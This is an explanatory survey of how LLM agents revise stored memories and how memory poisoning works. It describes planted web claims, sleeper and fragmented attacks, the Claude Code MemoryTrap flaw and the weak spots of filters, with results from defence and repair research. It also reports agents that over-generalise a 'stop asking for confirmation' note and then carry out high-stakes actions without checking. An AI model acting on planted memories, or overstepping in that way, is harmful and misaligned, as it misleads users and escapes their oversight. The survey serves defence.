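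In 1979, the AI researcher Jon Doyle addressed this problem by describing a truth maintenance system, a program that stores each belief with its justifications. A belief is "in" while at least one of its justifications holds and "out" when none does. If "Alice cycles to work" becomes "out", the program checks the beliefs that depended on it. The rain warning also becomes "out", but the note about changing clothes stays "in" because the running still justifies it.

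Johan de Kleer's version, from 1986, stores the sets of assumptions under which each conclusion holds. The note about changing clothes would have two sets, {cycles to work} and {runs before work}. The program can work out what follows with or without either assumption, without updating every label each time it switches to a different possibility. This would be useful when it's unclear how Alice travels and the assistant needs a plan that works either way.

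Both systems received their justifications from another program, which tracked exactly what it had used to reach each conclusion. Agent memories are ordinary sentences, and most memory systems don't record what each memory was derived from. A language model can infer the missing links, but it will make mistakes.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, attempted this with StateGraph, a successor to PACMI. StateGraph first gathers pairs of memories that might depend on each other, for example because they concern the same task or the user said "so" or "because". For each pair, StateGraph then uses a language model to judge whether one memory would still hold if the other were no longer valid. If it wouldn't, the link is strict. If it would still hold but with less support, the link is weak, and if it would be unaffected, StateGraph drops the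 link.

When a fact changes, StateGraph retires a memory that depends on it only if the dependence is strict and StateGraph finds no other support for the memory. It marks weakly dependent memories as uncertain. Suppose a user is free on Friday afternoon, and the agent has concluded that a 3pm review is possible. If the user then mentions a Friday afternoon flight, StateGraph should retire that conclusion and stop the agent from scheduling the review.

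The researchers wrote 50 test cases. In 40 of them, a change had consequences one or more steps away. They compared the memories each system retired with those it should have retired and calculated an F1 score, which falls when a system misses affected memories or retires unaffected ones.

| System | One step away | Two steps | Three or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 30.8 |
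| Zep / Graphiti | 67.4 | 50.3 | 34.6 |
| Full history in the prompt | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 |
| CUPMEM (the researchers' own version) | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 |
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 |

StateGraph's advantage grew with the number of steps between the new message and the memory, which makes sense because a message is less likely to resemble a memory three steps away. It also used about 12,500 tokens per case, compared with 90,600 for CUPMEM.

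But this is early evidence. StateGraph's own links scored only 61.7 on the same kind of measure. The researchers wrote the test themselves, it has just 10 cases with consequences three or more steps away, and they didn't record how many times they ran each system. On STALE, where someone else wrote the scenarios, StateGraph scored 52.0% and their version of CUPMEM scored 51.7%. Each STALE scenario contains only one change, so long chains may matter less there.

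#### Which belief should go?

Truth maintenance traces the consequences of removing a belief, but another rule has to choose which belief to remove. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed a formal theory of this choice, now called AGM after their initials. They treated a person's beliefs as a set of sentences together with everything that logically follows from them. When new information arrives, the revised set should include it, remain consistent and keep as much of the old set as possible.

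Suppose the assistant holds two beliefs, "Alice cycles to work" and "nobody cycles 40 kilometres to work". It then learns that she lives 40 kilometres from her office. The three beliefs can't all be true. Giving up either of the old ones would restore consistency, but logic alone doesn't determine which. AGM uses a selection function to choose, which is a rule for deciding which beliefs are more worth keeping. CUPMEM and PACMI use a language model's judgement for this.

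AGM also distinguishes revision, which adds a new belief, from contraction, which withdraws a belief without adding its opposite. Marking Alice's commute as unknown is a contraction, because the assistant stops believing that she cycles but doesn't conclude that she has stopped.

*From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of this research, describes several criticisms of the theory that also matter for agents. AGM doesn't separate beliefs that someone stated from beliefs derived from them, so it can't trace which conclusions have lost their support. Its original rules also put few limits on a series of revisions, whereas an agent's memory may change every day.

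AGM's most serious problem for an agent is that it always accepts new information. Zep also prioritizes newer facts, which would favour a planted claim like the one about the booking provider. A system could instead treat a web page as grounds for doubting something Alice said, but require her confirmation before retiring it.

### Retiring too much or too little

Current systems seem to retire too few memories. In the StateGraph tests, Wang and colleagues found that every system failed to retire outdated memories at a higher rate than it wrongly retired valid ones.

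| System | Wrongly retired | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 17.2% | 44.1% |
| Zep / Graphiti | 15.6% | 40.8% |
| Full history in the prompt | 12.1% | 33.8% |
| CUPMEM (the researchers' own version) | 10.6% | 29.6% |
| StateGraph | 5.2% | 10.8% |

Retiring memories more aggressively isn't a good solution. When StateGraph marked every memory it reached as stale, the share of wrongly retired memories rose from 5.2% to 25.0%. Removing only the check for other support raised it to 21.0%. The HorizonBench survey found that real users' preferences often survive a major life event, so aggressive retirement could lose a lot of correct information.

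The right balance depends on what the assistant is about to do. Let p be the probability that a memory is stale, S the cost of acting on it if it is, and L the loss from ignoring it if it is still true. Ignoring the memory is better when pS is greater than (1 − p)L, which means when

p > L / (S + L).

Suppose a month of bicycle parking costs £40, and Alice would lose £10 by paying daily if the assistant wrongly failed to book it. The assistant should book only if the chance that its cycling note is stale is below 10/(40 + 10), or 20%. On 5 October, the note is 207 days old. If commutes change every 200 days on average, the note has a 64% chance of being stale, even before the assistant considers Alice's new address, so it shouldn't book the parking based on that note.

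Asking Alice may be better still. Skipping the booking has an expected cost of 0.36 × £10, or about £3.60, so the assistant should ask if the question would bother her less than losing that amount. For a smaller decision, like whether to mention the weather, the assistant could use the note and state its assumption, as in "If you're still cycling, you may want a raincoat." Alice can then easily correct it.

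Keeping retired memories makes mistakes easier to undo, but somebody has to notice the mistake first. If the assistant wrongly keeps the cycling note active, Alice will eventually get bad advice and may correct it. If it wrongly retires the note about changing clothes, ordinary searches no longer return that note, and she may only notice that her mornings have become more rushed. A system that retires memories automatically should therefore list what it has retired and why, and let the user restore an entry.

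## How does unsafe content enter memory, and how long does it stay?

Unsafe content usually enters memory the same way as useful content. The agent reads something, saves a note about it, and in a later session treats the note as something it already knows. The note stays until a person or program removes it, although other memories may displace it from search results. In one test, a single planted instruction was still changing an agent's behaviour more than 30 sessions later.

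### How a web page becomes a memory

Alice's assistant picked up the claim about the "official" booking provider while comparing hotels. Faizan describes a nearly identical scenario in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, an article for the security company Forcepoint. A travel page names an official emergency booking provider in text that human readers can't see. The browsing tool extracts the hidden text too, and the agent saves the claim. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the agent recommends the attacker's company.

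The attacker never accesses the memory store directly. The model receives Alice's request and the web page as one stretch of text, with no firm boundary between her words and a stranger's.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels through which agents write to memory:

- **Explicit instruction:** some text tells the agent to remember something, and it does.
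- **Standing policy:** the agent's own instructions tell it to save useful information, and the model judges that a claim qualifies.
- **Compaction:** the context fills up or the session ends, and the claim survives into the summary.
- **Experience:** the agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including any harmful step.

Alice's note probably came through the second channel. A claim about her company's travel looked worth keeping, so the page didn't have to include any instructions.

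### Unsafe memories that nobody planted

Agents also write harmful notes when no attacker is involved. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes agents that misread why a task failed and stored the wrong explanation as a rule. In one case, an agent on the wrong category page of a website saw filters there and took them as proof that it was on the right page.

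A bad lesson can then cause similar tasks to fail. *Hippo* (2026) describes a system that learns from past tasks and gives an example from an earlier version of it. One task asked for popular software projects that a user had contributed to, and the expected answer was "N/A". The system stored a lesson about when to answer "N/A". It retrieved that lesson for three related tasks and answered "N/A" even though matching projects existed, and each task failed in all eight attempts. After the developers changed what the lesson-writing model could see, the system stored the steps for finding the projects instead, and all three tasks succeeded every time.

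Even a correct note can become unsafe if it is too broad. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. In new sessions, the agents then faced simulated high-stakes tasks that they should have checked with the user before carrying out. Without memory, they acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, the rate rose to 66–81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% for Claude Opus 4.7.

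One note said that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A model rated 93% of 599 such notes as broader than the original instruction. Better note-taking wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the agents still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases when they instead received the full transcript, which showed exactly what the user had been talking about.

Alice could create a memory like this by saying "no need to check with me" about a £5 courier fee. A filter for malicious content would not flag it.

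### Why monitoring one session isn't enough

The session that saves the booking provider and the session that recommends it each look ordinary when read separately. A monitor can connect them only if the software recorded which session wrote the memory.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a University of Calgary researcher describes 2,614 simulated attacks, each with several steps. Attacks that changed the agent's behaviour gradually, or waited for a particular trigger, could pass checks on individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions.

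Sometimes even the memory itself contains little to detect. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) divides planted memories into three levels. At the first, one record is openly harmful. At the second, several harmless-looking records become harmful when the agent retrieves them together. For example, an attacker might plant one record that Alice's company has a second booking provider, another that the provider handles urgent changes, and a third with the provider's address. At the third level, a record stays inactive until a certain situation arises, such as when the agent prepares a monthly report.

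Without defences, the ten models tested gave the attacker's intended response in 55% to 67% of cases. Checking each new record for consistency greatly reduced first-level attacks but didn't reliably stop the others.

### How often does an agent store planted content and use it?

Dash, Ge and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench to measure separately whether agents store planted content and whether they later use it. Each of its 3,240 attack cases plants content in something the agent reads during a task, such as an email or a file. After the session, a language model checks whether the content reached the memory store. The agent then gets a related question in a second session, to test whether it acts on the content.

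They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B.

| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Stored the planted content | 34.25% | 66.67% |
| Acted on it later, if stored | 17.40% | 64.70% |
| Stored it and acted on it | About 5% | About 43% |
| Stored a plausible false fact | 8.33% | 64.50% |

The third row multiplies the two rates for each attack type and averages the results. The study's headline figure, an average attack success of 50.46%, is the average of the two storage rates, so it includes many memories the agents never acted on.

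HERMES saves information more freely than OpenClaw and puts its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw has to search for a memory before using it. HERMES's design should also make it better at remembering useful information, so a developer who copied OpenClaw's design would probably lose some of that benefit. The test used only one model and often supplied the planted content in a labelled block instead of having the agent fetch it, so other set-ups could give different rates.

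Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied sleeper memory poisoning, in which a false memory about the user goes unused until a later conversation makes it relevant. They tested six models on 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory. To study the stages after saving, they put false memories directly in the store, so they could see how a model would use one even if it rarely saved any itself.

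The table shows three of the models on memories meant to change an agent's actions, such as where it uploads files.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored the false memory | 91.5% | 6.5% | 67% |
| Retrieved it for a related request | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| Acted on it once retrieved | 79% | 60% | 89% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored these memories, but it acted on most of those it retrieved. Its protection works mainly when it writes memories, so a false memory that gets in another way is still dangerous.

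Across all six models, the complete attack on an agent's actions worked in 3% to 66% of cases when the later request was related to the memory, and in at most 5% when it wasn't. The booking provider could therefore stay in memory unused for months, until the first time Alice has to change a flight.

The attacks also worked on live products, including ChatGPT and Claude, with 24 of 25 attempts succeeding on each. The researchers had picked these attacks from ones that had already succeeded, so the typical success rate would be lower.

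### Does it persist, and does it spread?

Suppose the assistant uses the planted provider to book a trip in June and then saves the memory "Booked Alice's June trip through the official provider". The store now holds two memories that support the false claim, and deleting the original leaves the new one in place.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often unsafe content enters memory and stays there. They ran agents through 155 sequences of everyday tasks, one task per session, and usually added a malicious instruction to a tool's output in the first session only. When a later search returned the planted content, they recorded whether it came from the original entry (persistence) or from an entry the system had since created or rewritten (propagation).

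The table shows results for the model GPT-5.6 Luna, with instructions that the researchers had tuned to each memory system.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved planted content | Share of those with a new or rewritten entry | Later tasks where the agent carried out the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93% | 63% | 44% |
| Memora | 93% | 52% | 30% |
| Letta | 72% | 54% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 72% | 46% | 21% |
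| Graphiti | 31% | 37% | 9% |

Without tuning, agents carried out the instruction in 8% to 21% of later tasks. Graphiti's rate was low even though it nearly always stored the instruction. Its searches return extracted facts, and in a run that the researchers inspected, those facts omitted the instruction.

Planted text may also spread more in some products than in the benchmark, which removes retrieved memories from each session's record before saving it. A system that saved everything in its context would copy the planted text more often.

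In longer sequences of up to 60 sessions of mixed work, the effect weakened over time in four of the five systems. Letta's agent kept carrying out the instruction in about 15% of tasks, probably because Letta supplies some core notes in every session.

The result changed when the agents already had a history of about 50 harmless conversations. Letta's agent never acted on the instruction in a later session, and the others did so in only 2% to 5% of tasks. Even such low rates accumulate over the tasks in a run, and the agent using Memora still carried out the instruction at least once in 45% of runs.

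Accidental errors can spread the same way. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent that retrieves a flawed record as an example, repeats the mistake, and saves the result as another example.

### MemoryTrap: a flaw in Claude Code

Researchers at Cisco found a way to plant instructions in Claude Code's memory that lasted across projects, sessions and reboots. They called it MemoryTrap (unrelated to *The Memory Trap*).

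In the researchers' demonstration, a user asked Claude Code to set up an unfamiliar software project and approved the installation of its packages. Code in the project then overwrote the memory files of every project on the computer and changed the settings so that planted text would reach the model with every prompt. Claude Code loaded memory files into its system prompt, the instructions that carry the most authority. When the researchers asked where to store a secret key, the agent told them to put it in the shared source code and gave no warning.

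Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that Claude Code treats the user's account as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. That is fair, since malicious code with a user's permissions can do plenty of harm without touching memory. But deleting the project would not have removed the planted instructions.

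The fix gives memories less authority but doesn't verify that they are genuine. The malicious code wrote to the files directly, so a check on what the model saves wouldn't have caught it.

### How common is this outside tests?

Companies are already trying to plant memories in AI assistants, but nobody has published a count of how often they succeed. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to influence what assistants remember. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

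All 31 were real businesses promoting themselves. Microsoft found that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour in its own Copilot.

The other attacks described here come from researchers. In November 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still presented memory poisoning mainly as something researchers were warning about. An earlier attack called MINJA stored its content more than 95% of the time, but TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* cautions that this was under idealised conditions. Real attacks may be less successful, but they may also go unnoticed, since a user who follows a bad recommendation has little reason to suspect that a stored memory caused it.

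### What do checks at the point of writing miss?

Before saving a memory, software can examine its wording, its source, and whether it conflicts with other memories, or it can ask the user. A plausible false claim can pass all of these checks.

**Filters** scan for suspicious text. Dash, Ge and colleagues tested four existing filters designed to catch malicious instructions. The best one caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as commands to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help.

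**Source labels** let software treat text from a web page differently from text written by the user. When Pulipaka and colleagues marked outside content as untrusted and told models not to form memories from it, the rate at which GPT-5.5 stored false memories about a user's preferences and beliefs fell from 99.8% to 1.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro still stored 68%.

A label identifies a memory's source but doesn't show whether the source is right. The screen in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) keeps a memory containing an instruction only if its source is trusted, so a false instruction on a trusted site could pass. Microsoft notes that reputable sites also carry comments from strangers. A request from one of the "Summarize with AI" buttons arrives as the user's own message, so a simple label would name Alice as the source. Labels can also disappear when a summary combines trusted and untrusted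 material. Cisco's Idan Habler calls this mixing "trust laundering" in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*.

**Quarantine** keeps a doubtful memory out of use until someone reviews it. Faizan proposes a risk score that adds 30 points for an unfamiliar company or contact, 20 for a sensitive category such as vendor information, and 40 for a conflict with an existing memory. Alice's planted provider would get 50 points, plus more for coming from an unknown page. But if her company really changed its provider, the correct new memory could get 90, because it would conflict with the old one. A reviewer can use the score to choose which memories to check, but still has to find out which provider is real. Faizan presents the method as a concept and reports no measure of its accuracy.

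**User confirmation** works well for things the user knows, such as how Alice gets to work. But she may not know her company's official booking provider, and she might confirm a wrong one because she assumes the assistant has looked it up. Attacks can also exploit a casual "yes" in the chat. In MPBench, attacks that waited for an ordinary affirmative reply from the user had the highest storage rate on OpenClaw, at 68%. A confirmation request should therefore appear outside the conversation and show the exact memory and its source.

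**Validation against known facts** is part of the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory framework (SSGM), which Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose but don't test. Let ΔM be a proposed update and M_core a set of protected facts. The system rejects the update if

ΔM ∧ M_core ⊨ ⊥,

which means that the two can't both be true. Alice's store had no earlier memory about a booking provider, so the planted claim would contradict nothing and pass. The rule can also block the truth. If "Alice cycles to work" were a protected fact, the system would reject her correction about the train. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of a user who changes address.

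SSGM also keeps an unchangeable log of the original inputs and periodically corrects the memory store against it. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε and the system corrects the store every N rewrites, the accumulated error stays near Nε or below instead of growing indefinitely. This helps with notes that become distorted over time, such as "mostly cycling" turning into "cycles". It wouldn't remove the booking provider, because the web page's claim is also in the log.

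**Testing a lesson before keeping it** works better for accidental errors. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) compares an agent's results with and without a new lesson, on similar tasks and on tasks where the lesson might not apply. If the lesson improves results on the similar tasks but worsens them on the others, the system rewrites it with a narrower condition. This could catch a rule like "never ask for confirmation", but it requires test tasks with known answers, which aren't available for a claim about a company's travel provider.

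The assistant could save "a web page says X is the official provider" and refuse to book through X until the company's own travel portal confirms it. An attacker would then also have to change the portal, which is much harder than publishing a web page.

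## Can a poisoned memory be found and repaired?

Operators can often find and remove a poisoned memory, but the repair tends to delete harmless memories too, or to miss entries the agent wrote based on the poisoned one. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted malicious memories in 24 agent set-ups and then had each agent repair its own store. On average, the agents removed the planted content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but they managed this in only 56.1% without also losing harmless memories they were supposed to keep.

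Suppose Alice's flight is cancelled, the assistant rebooks it through the planted "official" provider, and she pays £240 for a ticket that doesn't exist. A full recovery has six steps:

1. Alice or a monitoring program notices that the booking was bad.
2. The operator works out which memory led to it.
3. The operator traces what the assistant has written from that memory, such as "Booked Alice's June trip through the official provider".
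4. Software removes those entries or rebuilds them without the false claim.
5. The software leaves Alice's other memories alone.
6. The operator repeats the original request in a new session to check that the claim doesn't come back.

The operator should take suspect entries out of use before starting the repair, since Alice might ask for another booking while it is running. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a repair system with and without this precaution. Without it, the repair took about half as long, but every affected entry stayed available to the agent until the repair finished.

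Most repair methods begin at the third step. *Selective Revocation and Replay*, for example, starts from suspicious entries that somebody has already identified. Identifying them may be the hardest part, because the assistant had ten memories in its prompt when it made the booking, and nine were harmless.

### Replaying the harmful episode

One way to find the responsible memory is to run the episode again without it. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, do this for each memory that the agent retrieved. They define a memory's influence as

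influence(m) = h(original output) − h(output without m),

where h is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If the assistant stops recommending the fake provider when the provider note is missing, that note's influence is 1. Removing a note about Alice's seat preference changes nothing, so its influence is 0.

Comparing answers with and without a memory can miss its influence if a second memory has the same effect. If the note about the June booking is also in the prompt, both notes may score 0 for influence. MemAudit therefore adds a second score, which is high for memories that contradict others on similar subjects. It ranks memories by a weighted average of the two scores, with 60% of the weight on influence, and removes those at the top.

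Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit against MINJA, an attack that plants memories through ordinary conversation. In one task, the planted memories made the agent choose the wrong letter on multiple-choice questions that mentioned food. In the other, they made a shopping agent buy a particular brand when asked for a toothbrush. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 70% of the time on the questions and 83.3% of the time on the shopping task. After MemAudit deleted memories, the attack never succeeded. Deleting the same number at random did not help.

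That perfect result depended on the weighting. The attack still worked on 34% of the questions when influence had 40% of the weight, and on 29% when influence had 80%. An operator facing an unfamiliar attack wouldn't know the best weighting in advance.

MemAudit also failed when too much of the store was poisoned. It eliminated the attack on GPT-4o when planted memories made up 20% of the question-answering store, but at 25% the attack succeeded 60% of the time. At that level, the planted memories agreed with one another, so they no longer stood out, and removing any one of them made little difference. Tan and colleagues suggest rolling back the whole store in such cases.

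#### What the replay needs

To replay an episode, the auditor needs to know which memories were in the prompt. If the software didn't log them, the auditor has to repeat the search, which may return different memories if the store has changed since. For example, Alice might discover the bad ticket a month later, after the assistant has saved dozens of new travel notes. The event log in Anthropic's Managed Agents would help because it records which memory files the agent read.

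The auditor also needs a way to score harm. The experiments used exact tests, such as whether the agent had clicked "Buy Now" on the attacker's product. For Alice, somebody would have to write a test such as "the answer recommends this provider". The replay should also run in a simulated environment, because a live replay could buy another fake ticket.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, where they ran their own version of MemAudit on 150 cases. It removed 31% of the faulty memories and led to a correct answer in 32% of cases, even with access to the benchmark's own answer checker. Many of the cases involved outdated or mixed-up memories instead of planted ones, so the results don't contradict Tan and colleagues' figures, but they suggest the method may not carry over to other kinds of fault.

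### Finding the rest of the poison

The provider note may not be the only memory the attacker planted. The operator could search the store for suspicious wording, or look up where the note came from and remove everything else from the same source.

Searching by source worked far better in PurgeBench, a benchmark that Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, used to test seven recovery procedures. It plants 30 entries in a memory store, runs a procedure and calculates

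score = H(E, U) × R,

where E is the share of planted entries that the procedure eradicated, U is the share of useful memory it retained, R measures how well the store resists the poison's return, and H is the harmonic mean, 2EU / (E + U). A procedure that eradicates 80% of the poison and keeps 90% of the useful memory has a harmonic mean of about 0.85. If R is 0.75, its final score is about 0.64. Doing nothing scores 0 because E is 0, and wiping the store scores 0 because U is 0.

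Deleting every entry from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of the seven. The content detectors in Agent Memory Guard, a tool from the security organisation OWASP, scored 0.036. They look for typical attack phrases and leaked secrets, but most planted entries were plausible false statements.

Munirathinam calls a harmful instruction inside an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source "entangled poison". An example might be "Alice prefers aisle seats, and her flights always go through this provider". Wiping the whole store was the only automatic procedure that removed this kind of poison. Deleting just the entry would lose Alice's seat preference, so Munirathinam's tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. A better tool might remove only the harmful part.

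These scores come from a small test, and Munirathinam built both the benchmark and the recovery tool. The ranking makes sense, though, because a false claim can have ordinary wording but still has a source. Deleting by source requires accurate source labels, and "Summarize with AI" buttons can make those labels wrong. It could also delete true facts that the assistant learned from the web.

### Rolling back the whole store

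An operator who knows when the poisoning happened can restore an earlier version of the memory store instead of finding each bad entry. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this, which records every memory write in an append-only log and then saves a snapshot of the entire memory as a new version. A pointer called HEAD marks the version the agent currently reads.

To roll back, ChronoMem loads the old snapshot, moves HEAD to it and discards all later versions. The snapshots take up more space than the log alone, but the system doesn't have to rebuild the old state by replaying the log.

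Suppose Alice's store changed like this over two days:

| Version | Time | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Monday 17:00 | Adds "The Leeds meeting is on Wednesday" |
| 42 | Tuesday 10:00 | Adds the planted claim about the booking provider |
| 43 | Tuesday 14:00 | Corrects the Leeds meeting to Thursday |
| 44 | Tuesday 16:00 | Adds "Alice is allergic to nuts" |

On Tuesday evening, the operator discovers the planted claim and rolls back to version 41. This removes the claim and anything the assistant has since written based on it. But it also undoes two valid changes, so the store again lists the Leeds meeting on Wednesday and has no record of Alice's allergy. The operator should copy versions 42 to 44 before rolling back, so that they can restore those changes and keep evidence of the attack.

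Rollback is easy when it would undo only two valid changes. But a planted memory can go unused for months, and rolling back three months would undo hundreds of corrections. The old version may also have expired by then. Rollback is most useful soon after an attack, or when there is so much poison that the operator can't trust what remains.

ChronoMem also lets users describe the version they want, for example "go back to before the hotel search". In a test on long conversations, it chose the right version for 20.5% of such requests, and the right version was among its top five candidates for 38.9%. A wrong choice could keep the poisoned memory or discard good ones, so the software should show the user what a rollback would change before carrying it out.

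Telling the model to ignore anything it learned after Monday seems to be a poor substitute for removing the note about the fake provider. Su and colleagues tested such an instruction with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. Its answers scored 2.3% on a measure of overlap with the correct answers, compared with 36.1% when ChronoMem rolled back the store. ChronoMem's score was probably low partly because it often restored the wrong version.

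### Repairing only what depends on the poison

Alice's allergy has nothing to do with the booking provider, so a more selective repair would keep that memory. To make this possible, Wang and colleagues' software records which memories, claims and tool results the agent used at each step. When somebody identifies a bad memory, the software traces forward through this record to find what depended on it.

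In Alice's case, the assistant read her calendar, retrieved the provider note, concluded that her company uses this provider, and planned the booking. The software would delete the note and rerun the steps from that conclusion onwards. It would reuse the calendar entry and keep Tuesday's corrections, since neither depended on the note.

Like StateGraph, the software keeps an affected step or memory if it finds other support for it.

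Wang and colleagues tested this on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases, using GPT-4o. They identified the faulty memories for each method. The table shows how often the agent answered correctly after the repair, and how often a correct answer became wrong again when they repeated the user's last request with the repaired memory store.

| Repair method | Correct answer | Error returned | Harmless memories kept | Model calls |
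|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every retrieved memory | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Ask a model what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Follow dependencies, rerun affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Follow dependencies, rerun nearly everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

Following dependencies gave the most correct answers, but more than a quarter of them later became wrong again. Rerunning nearly everything cut that rate to 7.1% but took about four times as many model calls. The 18 extra calls would be worth making after a fraudulent payment.

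Most of the returning errors involved stale memories, so poisoned memories may be easier to fix. A separate test used 50 cases with only poisoned memories, usually several per case. Following dependencies to decide what to repair gave a correct answer in 68% of these cases, and 5.9% of the errors returned. Asking a model what to repair gave a correct answer in only 26%.

The tests provide little evidence about cleaning up derived memories, however. In the 150 cases, the software found 143 memories that might have needed removing because they derived from something faulty. It classified 141 of them as having other support and quarantined none of the 143. Its rule is lenient, because one unaffected source is enough to keep a memory, even if that source supports only part of it. The note "Booked Alice's June trip through the official provider" also draws on Alice's request for the trip, so it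 would probably survive with the false claim intact.

#### Withdraw first, then rebuild

MemoRepair takes the opposite approach. When a source becomes invalid, it withdraws every memory derived from that source, then tries to rebuild each one from the sources that remain. A rebuilt memory goes back into use only if it passes a set of checks and the software has repaired everything it depends on. The June booking note would be unavailable until the software had rewritten it without the word "official".

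Rebuilding every entry can take a lot of resources, so MemoRepair chooses which ones to repair. Each entry i has a value wᵢ and a repair cost cᵢ, and the system selects the set with the largest total of wᵢ − λcᵢ, where λ sets how much weight the repair cost gets. An entry can be in the set only if the entries it depends on are too.

For example, let λ be 1, and suppose Alice's travel summary has a value of 2 and takes 3 units of work to rebuild, for a net value of −1. A packing list that depends on the summary has a value of 4 and takes 1 unit, for a net value of 3. The summary isn't worth rebuilding by itself, but rebuilding both gives a total net value of 2, so MemoRepair rebuilds both. Zhao and colleagues show that minimum cut, a standard graph algorithm, always finds the best set of memories to rebuild.

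The MemoRepair paper compares its system with six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep. After a source changed or disappeared, those six left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries available to the agent. MemoRepair left none, which follows from its design as long as it has complete records of what each entry was derived from.

The agent loses a lot of memory in return. After deletions, MemoRepair restored 22.4% of the entries it had tried to save in a set of tool-use tasks and 5.1% in a set of long-running memory tasks. Trying to repair everything restored only slightly more, 24.6% and 5.5%, so the main obstacle was a lack of other evidence to rebuild from.

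#### A few missing links

Both approaches depend on complete provenance. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of affected entries stayed in use after the repair, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. One missing link can hide many entries. If the link from the provider note to Alice's travel summary is missing, the software won't find the summary or anything the assistant later wrote from it.

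Ding and colleagues found that most memory systems don't record these links, so an operator can't expect the same protection from adding MemoRepair to an existing store. A language model could guess the missing links, but StateGraph's mistakes at that task suggest it would miss more than 1% of them.

### When agents repair their own memory

Many users will just ask the agent to clean up its memory. MemSecBench tests this in 310 cases from everyday life, office work, and coding and science. Each case begins with an agent that has some harmless memories. The agent then encounters an attacker's content during an ordinary task. If the content gets into memory, the agent receives a general request to repair its memory that doesn't identify the planted content.

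Chen and colleagues ran every case on two agent programs, four memory systems and three models, making 24 combinations. The planted content reached memory in 84.2% of all cases. The repairs of those poisoned stores ended in one of four ways:

| Result of the repair | Share of poisoned cases |
|---|---|
| Removed the poison and kept every required memory | 56.1% |
| Removed the poison but lost a required memory | 30.2% |
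| Kept every required memory but left the poison | 6.4% |
| Left the poison and lost a required memory | 7.3% |

The harmless memories all survived in 62.5% of cases (the first and third rows combined). This measure is strict, since losing one required memory counts the same as losing all of them. But even one loss may matter. An agent that deletes the record of a nut allergy along with the fake provider has replaced one danger with another, and Alice may not notice.

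Repair success depended heavily on the agent program. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, OpenClaw fully repaired the memory in 93.3% of poisoned cases, while Hermes did so in only 24.0%. Chen and colleagues ran each case once per combination, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A company therefore can't judge how well its agent will recover from poisoning by considering only the model it uses.

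Wang and colleagues' better repair methods kept all the harmless memories because they started with a list of the faulty ones. The tests differ in other ways, but this suggests that agents lose harmless memories mainly because they don't know exactly what to remove. An agent should therefore show the user a list of the memories it plans to delete before it deletes them. Munirathinam's recovery tool has a preview mode for this, and by default the user can restore what it deletes.

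### Limiting the damage before anyone notices

A poisoned memory can be repaired only after someone notices it. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tries to prevent harm before then. It lets the agent read a doubtful memory but not take a sensitive action, such as a payment, based on that memory alone.

MemLineage attaches a digital signature to each memory, which shows who wrote it and reveals later tampering. A signature can't show that the content is trustworthy. The provider note, for example, would have a valid signature because the assistant itself wrote it. The system therefore also records which memories were in the agent's context when it wrote a new one, and estimates how much each contributed.

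Each memory has a risk level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external, such as a web page). A derived memory c gets the highest risk level among its parents p whose estimated contribution w(p, c) is above a threshold τ:

risk(c) = max { risk(p) : w(p, c) > τ }.

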